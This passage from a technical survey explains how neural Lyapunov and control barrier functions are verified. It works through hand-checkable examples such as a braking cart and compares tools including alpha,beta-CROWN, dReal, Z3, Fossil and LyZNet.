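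The gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one for each layer. Each matrix holds the layer's weights, scaled by the slopes of its units at the current input. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, bound this product one layer at a time, starting from the output. At each multiplication they replace the product of two uncertain quantities with linear bounds, which usually adds some slack, and multiplying the gradient by f adds more. In a ReLU network the slopes are always 0 or 1, so the gradient is constant within each linear region but jumps between regions.

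A ReLU network has kinks where its gradient jumps, and ∇V does not exist there. A ReLU Lyapunov function always has a kink at the target, the most important state, because the function is affine within each region and an affine function has no strict minimum inside a region. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the target must be a corner where several regions meet. They replace ∇V · f with the upper Dini derivative, which measures how fast V changes over ever shorter steps in the direction of motion. If the input is still to be chosen, both that direction and the piece of the network that determines the rate depend on the input.

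**Weights mean nothing on their own.** In the cart's formula, b is a braking rate, so an engineer can see that b = 5 is more than the brake can deliver. A network's weights have no such physical meaning, and different weights can give the same function, as in ReLU(v − 4) and ½ReLU(2v − 8). Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, lists this lack of interpretability among the common concerns about networks in control. Large polynomials are hardly easier to interpret, since one of degree eight in ten variables has up to 43,758 coefficients.

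Tanh networks are harder to analyse than polynomials because tanh contains exponentials. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from polynomial inequalities. This covers ReLU networks with polynomial dynamics, since max(0, z) splits a statement into two cases. A tanh unit computes (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), and no one yet knows whether an algorithm can decide every statement that also includes the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true. In practice, solvers for tanh networks allow a small numerical tolerance instead of deciding the exact statement.

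### Two small networks for the braking cart

The cart shows how a network can fit a valid function closely and still fail. Write the barrier function as h = d − S(v), where S(v) is the distance the function requires at speed v. Then ḣ = −v + S′(v)u. If S rises with speed, full braking is the best input and gives ḣ = 4S′(v) − v. Since ḣ must not be negative on the edge of the set, S′(v) must be at least v/4 there. The largest valid set has S(v) = v²/8, whose slope is exactly v/4 at every speed.

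**Cart network A** is

h = d − 0.5v − ReLU(v − 4).

Its S joins the points of v²/8 at 0, 4 and 8 m/s with straight lines. It never requires less distance than the valid function, and requires at most 0.5 m more. Every state with h ≥ 0 is therefore physically safe, meaning that a cart that brakes fully from there will stop in time.

The slope of S is 0.5 below 4 m/s and 1.5 above it, so the largest achievable ḣ is 2 − v on the first piece and 6 − v on the second. This is negative between 2 and 4 m/s and above 6 m/s, so the condition fails on those parts of the edge. Changing α doesn't help, because αh = 0 everywhere on the edge.

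Suppose a cart starts on the edge of network A's set, 8 m from the wall at 8 m/s, and brakes fully. When it has slowed to 6 m/s, it is 4.5 m from the wall. Network A requires 5 m at that speed, so the cart has left the set, although it goes on to stop exactly at the wall. A safety filter built on network A would have failed at the start, because staying in the set requires braking at 5.33 m/s² or more, which the cart cannot do. The set therefore cannot be proved invariant, even though the cart is in no danger.

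**Cart network B** corrects the slopes:

h = d − v − ReLU(v − 4).

Now S has slope 1 below 4 m/s and slope 2 above it, which are the largest values of v/4 on the two pieces. The best achievable ḣ is 4 − v on the first piece and 8 − v on the second. Neither is negative on its piece, so the set is control invariant.

| Function | Distance demanded at 8 m/s | Lowest value of the best ḣ on the edge | Valid? |
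|---|---|---|---|
| d − v²/8 | 8 m | 0 | yes |
| Network A | 8 m | −2 m/s | no |
| Network B | 12 m | 0 | yes |

Network B is valid because it requires an extra 4 m at top speed. With n equal pieces, the same construction requires 8(1 + 1/n) metres. A single piece gives 16 m, the same as the linear safety index with k = 2, and eight pieces give 9 m. A less cautious network needs more regions, and the verifier must check each one.

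Network B also has no margin, because the best ḣ is exactly zero at 4 and at 8 m/s. If the brake reached 3.99 m/s² instead of 4, the function would be invalid. A verifier whose bounds are even slightly loose at those speeds could not confirm that the function is valid.

Both networks are easy to check by hand because ḣ is affine in v on each piece, so it is enough to check its values at the ends of the pieces. Training a network to fit the values of v²/8 would produce one much closer to A than to B, since A fits better everywhere except at a standstill. But the proof depends on the slopes, and a good fit to the values does not guarantee suitable slopes.

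### What the complexity results establish

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It belongs to co-NP if every "no" has such a proof. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that answers every instance of one quickly, and most researchers expect that none exists.

It is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region pushes a ReLU network's output past a threshold. A list of which units are on and which are off serves as a short proof, because fixing those states makes the network affine and leaves only a linear program to solve. Finding the right list is difficult because m units have 2^m on-off patterns. Verification means showing that no such input exists, which is the co-NP version of the problem. Everett wrote in 2021 that exact solving times were often prohibitive for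 networks of reasonable size.

Polynomials are also hard to analyse in the worst case. Ahmadi and Parrilo show this by turning a logic puzzle into a polynomial of degree four. In the puzzle, each clause lists three statements, and the task is to set the variables to 0 or 1 so that exactly one statement in every clause is true. The polynomial has a term x²(1 − x)² for each variable x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and a squared term for each clause, which is zero when exactly one of its statements is true. The polynomial is therefore positive everywhere exactly when the puzzle has no solution. They then give all its terms the same degree and use the result as V in the system ẋ = −∇V, which is stable exactly when V is positive definite. Deciding the stability of cubic systems is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They also prove that deciding whether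 a set bounded by a quartic polynomial is invariant is NP-hard, even for linear dynamics.

These results concern how long particular algorithms take to answer questions that some algorithm can answer. There may be no algorithm that decides stability itself. Vladimir Arnold asked in the 1970s whether any algorithm can decide stability for all polynomial systems of a fixed degree, and conjectured that none can once the degree and dimension are high enough. Liu and Fitzsimmons still describe the question as unresolved in 2026. Checking a given polynomial V is simpler, and Tarski's theorem shows that an algorithm can do it.

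Yarbrough and colleagues argue that deciding whether a ReLU Lyapunov function is positive definite is co-NP-complete, and so is deciding whether it decreases along the dynamics. This means that each question is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP (hardness), and that every invalid function has a counterexample that a computer can check quickly (membership).

Membership is straightforward for positive definiteness, which does not depend on the dynamics. If the network is zero or negative at some state other than the origin, it is also zero or negative at some region's corner that is not the origin, and that corner has a short exact description.

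For the decrease condition, the proof simply states that a counterexample point can be checked in polynomial time. Whether this is true depends on f, about which the paper assumes only that it is continuously differentiable and has a single equilibrium. That assumption is too weak for two reasons:

- The computer has to determine the sign of ∇V · f at the point. If f contains sines or exponentials, numerical evaluation may never settle whether the value is exactly zero or just below it. Several of the paper's own test systems contain such functions, including those with tanh controllers.
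- The counterexample needs a short description. If V̇ = −(x² − 2)² on some region, strict decrease fails only at ±√2, which no finite decimal represents. A single number of this kind can be described by its equation, but for polynomials in many variables nobody knows how to keep such descriptions short in every case.

Membership in NP holds for dynamics that are affine on each of a manageable number of pieces, because linear programming can find a suitable point. It also holds for quadratic dynamics with rational coefficients, because Stephen Vavasis proved in 1990 that quadratic programming is in NP. The paper's argument does not establish membership for general smooth dynamics.

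The hardness half of the proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a quadratic function reaches zero somewhere in a polyhedron. It sets the gradient of V to (1, …, 1) on that polyhedron and divides the quadratic among the components of f. It does not show that V can be extended beyond the polyhedron to a positive definite function, or that the origin is the only equilibrium of the resulting f. The conclusion is plausible, but the argument needs those steps.

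A worst-case result of this kind is limited evidence about how hard a particular robot is to verify. Ahmadi and Parrilo stress that it shows only that hard instances exist once the number of variables is large. It need not produce an explicit example or show that one occurs at a realistic size. For a fixed number of state variables, the number of regions of a one-layer network grows only as a power of its width. With two state variables, 100 units give at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can easily handle.

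The worst case also does not describe the networks that training produces. Yarbrough and colleagues trained Lyapunov functions with three layers of eight units for a ten-state epidemic model. These functions had about a hundred regions, and checking a valid function took roughly three seconds. The designer can also choose a network that is easier to verify.

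## Stating the conditions so that a verifier can check them

The Lyapunov theorems concern sublevel sets, whose shape depends on the function being tested. But many verifiers accept only a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Li and colleagues' tutorial explains one of these verifiers, α,β-CROWN, which tries to prove that a formula is positive at every point of a box.

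Requiring V to decrease on the whole box, then looking for a sublevel set inside it, often fails even when V is valid. For example, on the box from −2 to 2, the system ẋ = −x + x³ has equilibria at ±1, where the state doesn't move and so no function can decrease. Yet V = ½x² proves convergence to the origin from every state between them. The decrease condition must therefore exclude states outside the sublevel set being certified.

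### Turning "if" into "or"

The claim to prove is "if V(x) < ρ, then V decreases at x", for some level ρ. An if-then claim is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. It therefore means the same as

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases at x,

and a verifier can check this at every x in the box. For V = ½x² and ρ = 0.4, the first alternative holds for |x| ≥ 0.894 and the second for 0 < |x| < 1. Together they cover the whole box except x = 0, which needs separate treatment.

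α,β-CROWN computes bounds for all the alternatives at once. It can discard a piece of the box as soon as the bounds prove one of them there, so where V is clearly above ρ the dynamics don't matter. Conditions joined by "and" become separate problems, all of which have to succeed.

### Discrete time: the next state must stay in the box

Let B be the box and g the map from each state to the next. Li and colleagues assume that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and check that every x in B satisfies

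V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B,

where κ > 0 is the fraction of V that each step must remove. If x is in the box with V(x) < ρ, the next state is also in the box and has a lower V, so the same argument applies again. The states of B with V < ρ are therefore forward invariant and belong to the region of attraction. With n state variables, g(x) ∈ B is a list of 2n inequalities, which makes 2n + 1 either-or problems in all.

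If the conditions omit g(x) ∈ B, a verifier can accept a false claim. The Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system from 2011, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, illustrates the problem when simulated in steps of 0.1 seconds. From (10, 10) the next state is (19, 9), and V = x₁² + 26x₂² falls from 2,700 to 2,467. The decrease condition holds for this step, but the state is now outside the box [−10, 10]², where the verifier has not checked the condition.

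The assumption that V is positive matters as much. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives the example of a state that doubles at every step, x⁺ = 2x, on the set |x| ≤ ½. This system is unstable, but a function that peaks at the equilibrium, such as 1 − x², still decreases at every nonzero state in the set. If designers don't build positivity into the formula for V, the verifier has to prove it too.

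### Continuous time: a shell and the faces of the box

In continuous time, Li and colleagues check the decrease only on a shell between two levels, 0 < c₁ < c₂. Every x in B must satisfy

V(x) < c₁, or V(x) > c₂, or V̇(x) ≤ −κV(x).

A second condition stops trajectories from escaping through the sides of the box. At every point on a face of B,

V(x) > c₂, or the velocity does not point out of the box.

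The condition requires ẋᵢ ≤ 0 on the face where xᵢ is at its upper limit and ẋᵢ ≥ 0 on the opposite face. Each face is a box with one variable fixed, so a verifier can check the 2n faces as separate, smaller problems.

If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in B with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ and stays there. V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt) on the way, so the trajectory reaches V ≤ c₁ within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ seconds.

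Neither condition restricts V where it is below c₁. Li and colleagues point out that this inner set is small in practice, but V could also fall below c₁ in a part of the box far from the target, and a trajectory could end there. The verifier therefore also needs to check that V exceeds c₁ everywhere outside a stated neighbourhood of the target.

### Barrier functions: only the corners of the input set

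The control barrier condition is harder to state because it has the form "for every state, some allowed input works", while the verifier can only prove claims about every point. The condition therefore has to be rewritten without "some allowed input".

For control-affine dynamics, ḣ is linear in the input: ḣ = p(x) + q(x)·u. Suppose the allowed set U is a polytope, a region with flat sides such as a box. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so the value of ḣ at any input is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so some corner is always a best input. Li and colleagues therefore check that

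h(x) < 0, or the largest ḣ(x, u) over the corners u of U is at least −αh(x).

The braking cart's input range has two corners, u = 0 and u = 4. At d = 7 m and v = 8 m/s, where the invalid function with b = 5 leaves a filter without a safe input, these corners give ḣ = −8 and ḣ = −1.6. With α = 1, both values are below −h = −0.6, so a verifier does not need to check the inputs in between.

If a machine has m separately limited inputs, U has 2^m corners, or 16 for four inputs. The verifier doesn't have to list them, because the best choice sets each input to its upper limit if its coefficient in q(x) is positive and to its lower limit otherwise. If ḣ is not linear in u, the best input may lie inside U. Checking the corners is then still sound, because each corner is an allowed input, but failure at every corner no longer refutes the function.

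This formula also requires the box to contain the whole set h ≥ 0. The cart's set has no upper limit on distance, so no box contains it. Cutting the set off at d = 20 m and v = 8 m/s is valid only because d never grows and braking never raises v, so the cart cannot leave through those faces. At v = 0, the controller has to release the brake to keep v from becoming negative, and u = 0 also satisfies the barrier condition there. On other systems, the input that is best for ḣ might push the state out through a face, so a single input has to satisfy the barrier condition and keep the state inside the box.

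### Decrease on a box does not prove convergence from the box

A proof that V decreases throughout a box establishes convergence only for trajectories that stay inside the box. It is often mistaken for a proof of convergence from every starting point in the box.

On the square [−10, 10]², V = x₁² + 26x₂² decreases along the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system at every state except the origin. But at (10, 10), ẋ₁ = −10 + 100 = 90, so the state leaves the square at once. On the right-hand edge, ẋ₁ = 10(x₂ − 1), which is positive for x₂ > 1, so trajectories leave through 45% of that edge and the same share of the left-hand edge.

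Trajectories from many starting states leave the square. From x₂ = 10, |x₁| grows about 810-fold before it shrinks, so the trajectory stays in the square only if |x₁| starts below about 0.012.

| Set of states in the square | Share of its area |
|---|---|
| V decreases (all but the origin) | 100% |
| The trajectory never leaves the square | 65% |
| V ≤ 126, proved invariant with the face condition | 19% |
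| V < 100, which stays clear of the edges | 15% |

The level 126 comes from the face condition. Trajectories leave only where |x₁| = 10 and x₂ > 1, and V exceeds 100 + 26 = 126 there. Requiring the sublevel set to avoid the edges is simpler, but it certifies a smaller region.

The Hyperlyve paper by Yarbrough and colleagues uses this square as a test domain and claims to prove asymptotic stability "throughout the domain of interest". Its tests establish that the network is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere and decreasing inside every activation region, but none of them concerns the faces. The conclusion is true for this system, as the proof with a logarithm shows, but the tests don't imply it. They use the dynamics only inside the square, so the same network would also pass for a system that has the same dynamics there but in which states that leave the square never return.

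The error also affects the comparison with other tools. Yarbrough and colleagues say that certifying a given domain usually yields a much larger certified volume than certifying a region of attraction, but they are comparing the volume of states where V decreases with the volume of states from which the system converges. In the table above, those two volumes would be 100% and 19% for the same V.

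In another of their test systems, a two-link robot arm, they limit two joint angles and two joint speeds to ±π/8. If an angle is at its upper limit and its speed is positive, the arm leaves the domain immediately, whatever the controller does. This happens on half of that face of the domain, and the same is true of any box of positions and velocities. The claim that no trajectory leaves the domain does hold for their epidemic model, where each infection level lies between 0 and 1, because a node at level 1 can only recover and a node at level 0 can't fall further. Yarbrough and colleagues had framed the problem more carefully in their first Hyperlyve paper, in May 2026, where they asked only whether the network meets the Lyapunov conditions inside the region.

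Another way to deal with the mismatch is to make the box invariant. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a controller that a vendor submits to a regulator and that nobody may retrain. They train an invertible network to change the coordinates of the state space until a box in the new coordinates appears to map into itself. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that it does. If the proof succeeds, the inverse network maps the box to a curved invariant set in the original coordinates. The method succeeded on all 45 test systems, while a baseline adapted from earlier work succeeded on none. Invariance guarantees that a state starting in the set stays there, but not that it converges.

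### The gap at the equilibrium

At the target state, V̇ and −κV are both zero, and close to it they differ by less than any numerical error. Splitting the box doesn't help, because one piece always contains the target, and no correct upper bound on V̇ over that piece can be below zero. An interval solver therefore can't certify the condition there, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) explains. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium appear as potential counterexamples, even if V is valid.

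Barrier functions can have the same problem. α,β-CROWN's interface accepts only strict inequalities, but h = d − v²/8 satisfies the cart's condition with equality along its whole edge. Computing h for a slightly weaker brake, b = 3.9, raises the best ḣ on the edge to 0.026v, which leaves a margin at every speed except zero.

The usual remedy is to exclude a small neighbourhood of the origin from the check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out a ball of radius η and skips any piece of the box whose farthest corner lies within η of the origin. A tolerance has a similar effect. In one of their code examples, Li and colleagues require only V(g(x)) < (1 − κ)V(x) + 10⁻⁶, with κ = 0.1. For trajectories that stay in the box, this proves only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, the tolerance divided by κ.

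Yarbrough and colleagues compare the radii that several tools leave out:

- **Hyperlyve:** 10⁻⁶
- **Fossil**, which uses the SMT solver dReal: about 10⁻⁴
- **LyZNet**, which also uses dReal: about 10⁻²

They attribute Hyperlyve's small radius to its ReLU network, whose gradient is constant on each region, so the verifier only needs to bound f. The function's shape also helps. For ẋ = −x, the smooth function V = x² gives V̇ = −2x², while V = |x|, which two ReLU units can represent, gives V̇ = −|x|. If numerical errors can reach 10⁻⁸, the check of x² is unreliable within 0.00007 of the target, while the check of |x| is unreliable only within 10⁻⁸.

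The remaining guarantee depends on the shape of the excluded set. A trajectory can enter an excluded ball and leave it again, but V can't then exceed its maximum on the ball, so the trajectory ends up in the sublevel set for that maximum. For V = x₁² + 26x₂² and a ball of radius r, this set extends to 5.1r along the x₁ axis. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* excludes a small sublevel set instead, so a trajectory that enters it never leaves. Yarbrough and colleagues give its size as about 0.1, but this is a value of a rescaled V, so it isn't directly comparable with the distances above.

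Either way, the result is practical stability, meaning that the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays there. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* acknowledges that this does not establish asymptotic stability. The state might circle the target forever at a tiny distance. That would be harmless for many machines, but the certificate should include this limitation.

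### Closing the gap with a quadratic

A second energy function can cover the missing neighbourhood. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, take it from the linearised system. They write the dynamics as f(x) = Ax + R(x), where A is the linearisation and R is the remainder, which is negligible compared with x near the origin. If A is stable, solving AᵀP + PA = −Q for a positive definite Q gives a quadratic V_P = xᵀPx with

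V̇_P = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀP R(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. It is therefore enough to show 2xᵀP R(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for some r < λ. Checking this directly would fail, since both sides vanish at the origin, so Liu, Meng and colleagues first divide out ‖x‖². By the mean value theorem, the inequality holds on a sublevel set of V_P if every state in that set satisfies

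2‖P · DR(x)‖ ≤ r,

where DR is the matrix of derivatives of R. At the origin the left side is zero and the right side is positive, which leaves the solver a margin.

For the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, A = −I and R = (x₁x₂, 0). With Q = I and P = ½I, the left side equals ‖x‖, so taking r = 0.99 proves convergence from every state within 0.99 of the origin.

Liu, Meng and colleagues then connect this local proof to the network W with three further checks:

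1. W decreases by a fixed margin wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂.
2. Every state with W ≤ c₁ lies in the sublevel set that the quadratic has already certified.
3. The set W ≤ c₂ does not touch the boundary of the box.

Every trajectory that starts in W ≤ c₂ now reaches the quadratic's set and converges from there. In the example, suppose a verifier left out a disc of radius 0.01 when checking V = x₁² + 26x₂². The sublevel set V ≤ 0.0026 contains that disc and extends 0.051 from the origin, well within the 0.99 that the quadratic covers.

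A smaller excluded radius therefore does not always mean a stronger result. LyZNet excludes a radius of 10⁻² around the target from the network's check, but it uses a quadratic to prove convergence all the way to the target. Hyperlyve excludes a radius of only 10⁻⁶ but has no proof inside it, though its users could add the same quadratic.

The repair works only if all eigenvalues of the linearisation have negative real parts, so it fails for ẋ = −x³, which is stable but has the linearisation ẋ = 0. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) also splits the verification by region, using a homogeneous perturbation bound near the origin and a solver on the outer shell and the boundary of the box. A second function may be unnecessary if the network is smooth. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025)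 bounds the Taylor remainder of the network's gradient to find a neighbourhood in which the network strictly decreases along trajectories.

### What a stated certificate must contain

A certificate must include six things for a reader to know what it proves. The table lists them for two functions that a reader can check by hand.

| | Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system | Braking cart |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ | ḋ = −v, v̇ = −u |
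| Domain | x₁ and x₂ from −10 to 10, faces checked | d from 0 to 20 m, v from 0 to 8 m/s, faces checked |
| Input set | no input | u from 0 to 4 m/s² |
| Function and level | x₁² + 26x₂² ≤ 126 | d − v²/8 ≥ 0 |
| Margin | V̇ ≤ −0.03V | none: the best ḣ on the edge is 0 |
| Excluded neighbourhood | none | none |

The permitted starting states are those in the domain that also meet the level.

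## Checking the conditions with SMT solvers

A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver looks for numbers that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Lyapunov and barrier conditions are claims about every state in a box, so the engineer gives the solver the opposite claim, that some state in the box breaks a condition. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such state exists, which proves the original claim. The answer "sat" comes with a counterexample, a state that breaks a condition.

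For a Lyapunov function, the formula is true when x lies in the box, x is not the target, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues send the two alternatives to the solver separately, because a solution to either one refutes the candidate and smaller formulas are easier to solve.

### The two cart networks as formulas

Cart network A is h = d − 0.5v − ReLU(v − 4). Full braking is always the best input, so the solver has to find a state on the edge h = 0 where ḣ is negative even under full braking. The ReLU unit splits the formula into two cases:

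v ≤ 4, d = 0.5v and 2 − v < 0; or

4 < v ≤ 8, d = 1.5v − 4 and 6 − v < 0.

Any speed between 2 and 4 m/s satisfies the first line. For example, at v = 3 and d = 1.5, the best ḣ is −1 m/s, so the solver returns "sat" and network A fails.

For cart network B, the last inequality becomes 4 − v < 0 in one case and 8 − v < 0 in the other. Neither can hold at the speeds its case allows, so an exact solver returns "unsat". This proves that B is valid, although its condition holds with equality at 4 and 8 m/s.

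Z3 solves formulas like these exactly. It picks a case for each ReLU unit and checks whether the resulting constraints contradict one another. It also has a sound and complete procedure for polynomial inequalities, so it can check a polynomial Lyapunov function without excluding a neighbourhood of the target. It has no such procedure for sines, exponentials or tanh.

### How dReal handles tanh

dReal, another SMT solver, accepts these functions. Its main technique is interval constraint propagation, which keeps a range for each variable and uses the constraints to shrink it. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, give a network small enough to check by hand:

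g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 1.5.

To prove that g is never negative for x ≥ 0, the solver looks for an x ≥ 0 with g(x) < 0. Such an x would need

3 tanh(1 − x) > tanh(2 − 2x) + 1.5.

For x between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at least 1.5, so tanh(1 − x) must exceed 0.5, which is true only for x < 0.451. On this range tanh(2 − 2x) is above 0.8, so the left-hand side would have to exceed 2.3. Its largest value is 3 tanh(1) ≈ 2.285, so no x between 0 and 1 satisfies the inequality. For x ≥ 1, g is above 0.5, because −3 tanh(1 − x) is not negative and tanh(2 − 2x) is greater than −1. Both cases are ruled out, so the answer is "unsat".

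On harder formulas, the ranges stop shrinking before they are empty. The solver then splits one range in two and continues with each half.

### What a δ-weakened answer means

The splitting has to stop at some point, so the user chooses a small tolerance δ. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define the δ-weakening of a formula as a version that allows numerical errors of up to δ, so that t > 0 becomes t > −δ. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

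- **unsat:** the original formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat:** the weakened formula has a solution.

Gao and colleagues proved that such procedures exist for bounded variables, even when the formula contains sines and exponentials. The tolerance avoids the open question of whether an algorithm can decide every exact statement with exponentials.

An "unsat" answer is a proof for any value of δ. A "δ-sat" answer may be spurious, because the returned state may satisfy every condition. This happens with cart network B, where the first case requires only 4 − v < 0.01 when δ = 0.01. A speed of 3.995 m/s meets this requirement, although the best ḣ there is +0.005 m/s. Reducing δ doesn't help, because v = 4 satisfies the weakened inequality for every δ > 0.

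A margin solves the problem. Raising both of B's coefficients by 1% gives

h = d − 1.01v − 1.01 ReLU(v − 4).

The best ḣ is now 4.04 − v on the lower piece and 8.08 − v on the upper one, so it never falls below 0.04. A solution to the weakened formula would need a speed above 4.03 m/s on the lower piece or 8.07 m/s on the upper one, but the weakening extends the pieces only to 4.01 and 8.01 m/s, so dReal can return "unsat". The cart must stay an extra 12 cm from the wall at top speed.

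A Lyapunov function has no such margin near the target, so dReal always finds spurious counterexamples there unless the user excludes a neighbourhood of the target. Spurious counterexamples are harmless as extra training data, but Edwards and colleagues warn that they can prevent a procedure from ever accepting a valid candidate.

*Descriptive Control Theory*, a 2014 proposal for applying these ideas to control, describes dReal as producing logical proofs that a theorem prover can check. An engineer who checks the proofs this way doesn't have to trust the solver's own code.

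SMT solvers can also handle formulas of the form "for every state, some input". *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended δ-complete solving to such formulas. Edwards and colleagues avoid these formulas because solving them scales poorly, so they fix a controller first and verify the closed loop.

### Neural Lyapunov Control

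In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) trained a controller and a two-layer tanh Lyapunov function together and used dReal to search for counterexamples. For an inverted pendulum with two state variables, dReal found none within a distance of 6 from the upright position. The verified radius was 0.8 for a vehicle following a circular path and 0.5 for a two-link robot arm with four state variables. The example with the most state variables was a ducted fan, with six. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction three to six times larger than those of a standard linear controller.

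Chang and colleagues' proofs are weaker than their phrase "provable guarantee of stability" suggests. The checks exclude a ball around the target, so they show only practical stability, as Abate and colleagues pointed out. For the robot arm, the ball's radius was 0.1, a fifth of the verified radius. Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly for the fan and the arm to avoid numerical trouble in dReal, so the "unsat" results for these two systems apply to the relaxed conditions.

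The pendulum is also an easy test case. Liu and colleagues used their tool LyZNet to prove global stability for a pendulum with a linear controller in one millisecond, using a quadratic function. With Q = I, their test requires 2‖P · DR(x)‖ < 1, where R is the remainder of the linearisation. For this pendulum, the only nonzero entry of DR is cos x₁ − 1, which lies between −2 and 0, so the left-hand side is at most 0.98 at every state.

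### Exact verification with squared units

Abate and colleagues replaced the tanh activation with squaring, so that V is a polynomial and Z3 can check it exactly. This removes the excluded ball, so a successful check proves asymptotic stability. For their main example, the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, they used one layer of 50 units and verified a function on a domain of radius 500. Training and verification took 12 seconds, including 1.3 seconds in Z3. On the same system, Chang and colleagues' method succeeded at radius 1 and timed out on larger domains. Abate and colleagues also verified functions at radius 1,000 for two systems with three state variables, in 0.3 and 33 seconds. These comparisons covered only states with non-negative coordinates.

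The functions prove convergence from a much smaller region than the large radii suggest. A single layer of squared units without constants computes a sum of squares of linear expressions, so V is quadratic regardless of the number of units. As on the square [−10, 10]², a quadratic x₁² + c·x₂² that decreases on the whole domain has very thin sublevel sets. At radius 500, the largest sublevel set inside the circle reaches 500 along one axis but only 2 along the other, so it proves convergence from 0.4% of the circle's area. Abate and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as stable "within" the domain.

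Edwards and colleagues later defined a separate certificate for a set of starting states chosen in advance. These states must all lie inside a verified sublevel set.

Deeper networks give polynomials of higher degree, but they were much harder to verify. All five two-layer networks succeeded at radius 50. Only one, with layers of 10 and 5 units, succeeded at radius 100, and none succeeded at radius 200.

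### Fossil

Abate's group developed this procedure into the tool Fossil, released in 2021. *Fossil 2.0* (2023) added more kinds of certificate and the option of training a controller alongside the certificate. It uses Z3 for polynomial formulas and dReal for the rest. Before verification it rounds the network's coefficients, because very small or awkward numbers slow the solver down. The proof applies to the rounded function, which the tool returns.

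Almost all the benchmarks that Edwards and colleagues report have two or three state variables and layers of 4 to 16 units. Successful runs took 12 seconds on average for a three-state system with a barrier function of 15 tanh units. The one larger benchmark has eight state variables and took 52 seconds on average, but its barrier function is linear, so the result is little evidence of how networks scale.

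Solving times also varied widely between runs. For a three-state region of attraction with eight squared units, ten runs from different random starting weights took between 1.2 and 288 seconds, with nearly all of that time spent in the solver.

Liu and colleagues tried Fossil 2.0 on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test system. The tool verified a smaller region than the one they obtained with a quadratic function.

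### Enlarging the region with Zubov's equation

Lyapunov's conditions don't require the sublevel sets of V to fill the true region of attraction. LyZNet therefore trains its network to solve Zubov's equation,

Ẇ = −Ψ(x)(1 − W),

where Ψ is a chosen function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The solution W is zero at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the boundary of the region of attraction. For ẋ = −x + x³ with Ψ = 2x², the solution is W = x², because

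Ẇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

The set W < 1 is the interval between −1 and 1, which is the whole region of attraction.

A trained network solves the equation only approximately, but the proof doesn't depend on the solution's accuracy. dReal checks the ordinary decrease condition and finds the highest level of W up to which the condition holds. Training errors lower this level, which shrinks the certified region.

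Liu and colleagues verified networks with two layers of 30 tanh units on systems with two state variables. They compared the results with sixth-degree sum-of-squares functions:

| System | Share of true region, network | Share of true region, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Reversed Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.2% | 70.9% |
| Two-machine power system | 82.3% | 18.5% |

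The parameter μ controls the oscillator's stiffness. The power system contains sine terms, which the sum-of-squares method had to replace with a Taylor expansion. Verification took 200 to 2,000 seconds on a laptop. For μ = 1, it took 16 minutes to gain less than one percentage point, so the network is worthwhile mainly on the other two systems.

### Why the cost climbs

Interval methods divide the box into pieces, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the pieces must be a twentieth as wide as the box, two variables require 400 pieces and six require 64 million. Adding tanh units requires even smaller pieces, because each unit appears several times in V̇ and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as if it could vary independently, which loosens the bounds.

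The size of the box also affects solving time. Liu and colleagues checked a quadratic for a system with ten state variables. dReal took 0.2 seconds when each variable ranged from −1 to 1, and 4.3 seconds for −4 to 4. For −10 to 10, it gave no answer in 12 hours. Treating the system as five connected two-variable systems reduced the time on the largest box to 2 seconds. They could also verify neural functions for this system if they kept the networks simple, but the regions were smaller than the quadratic's.

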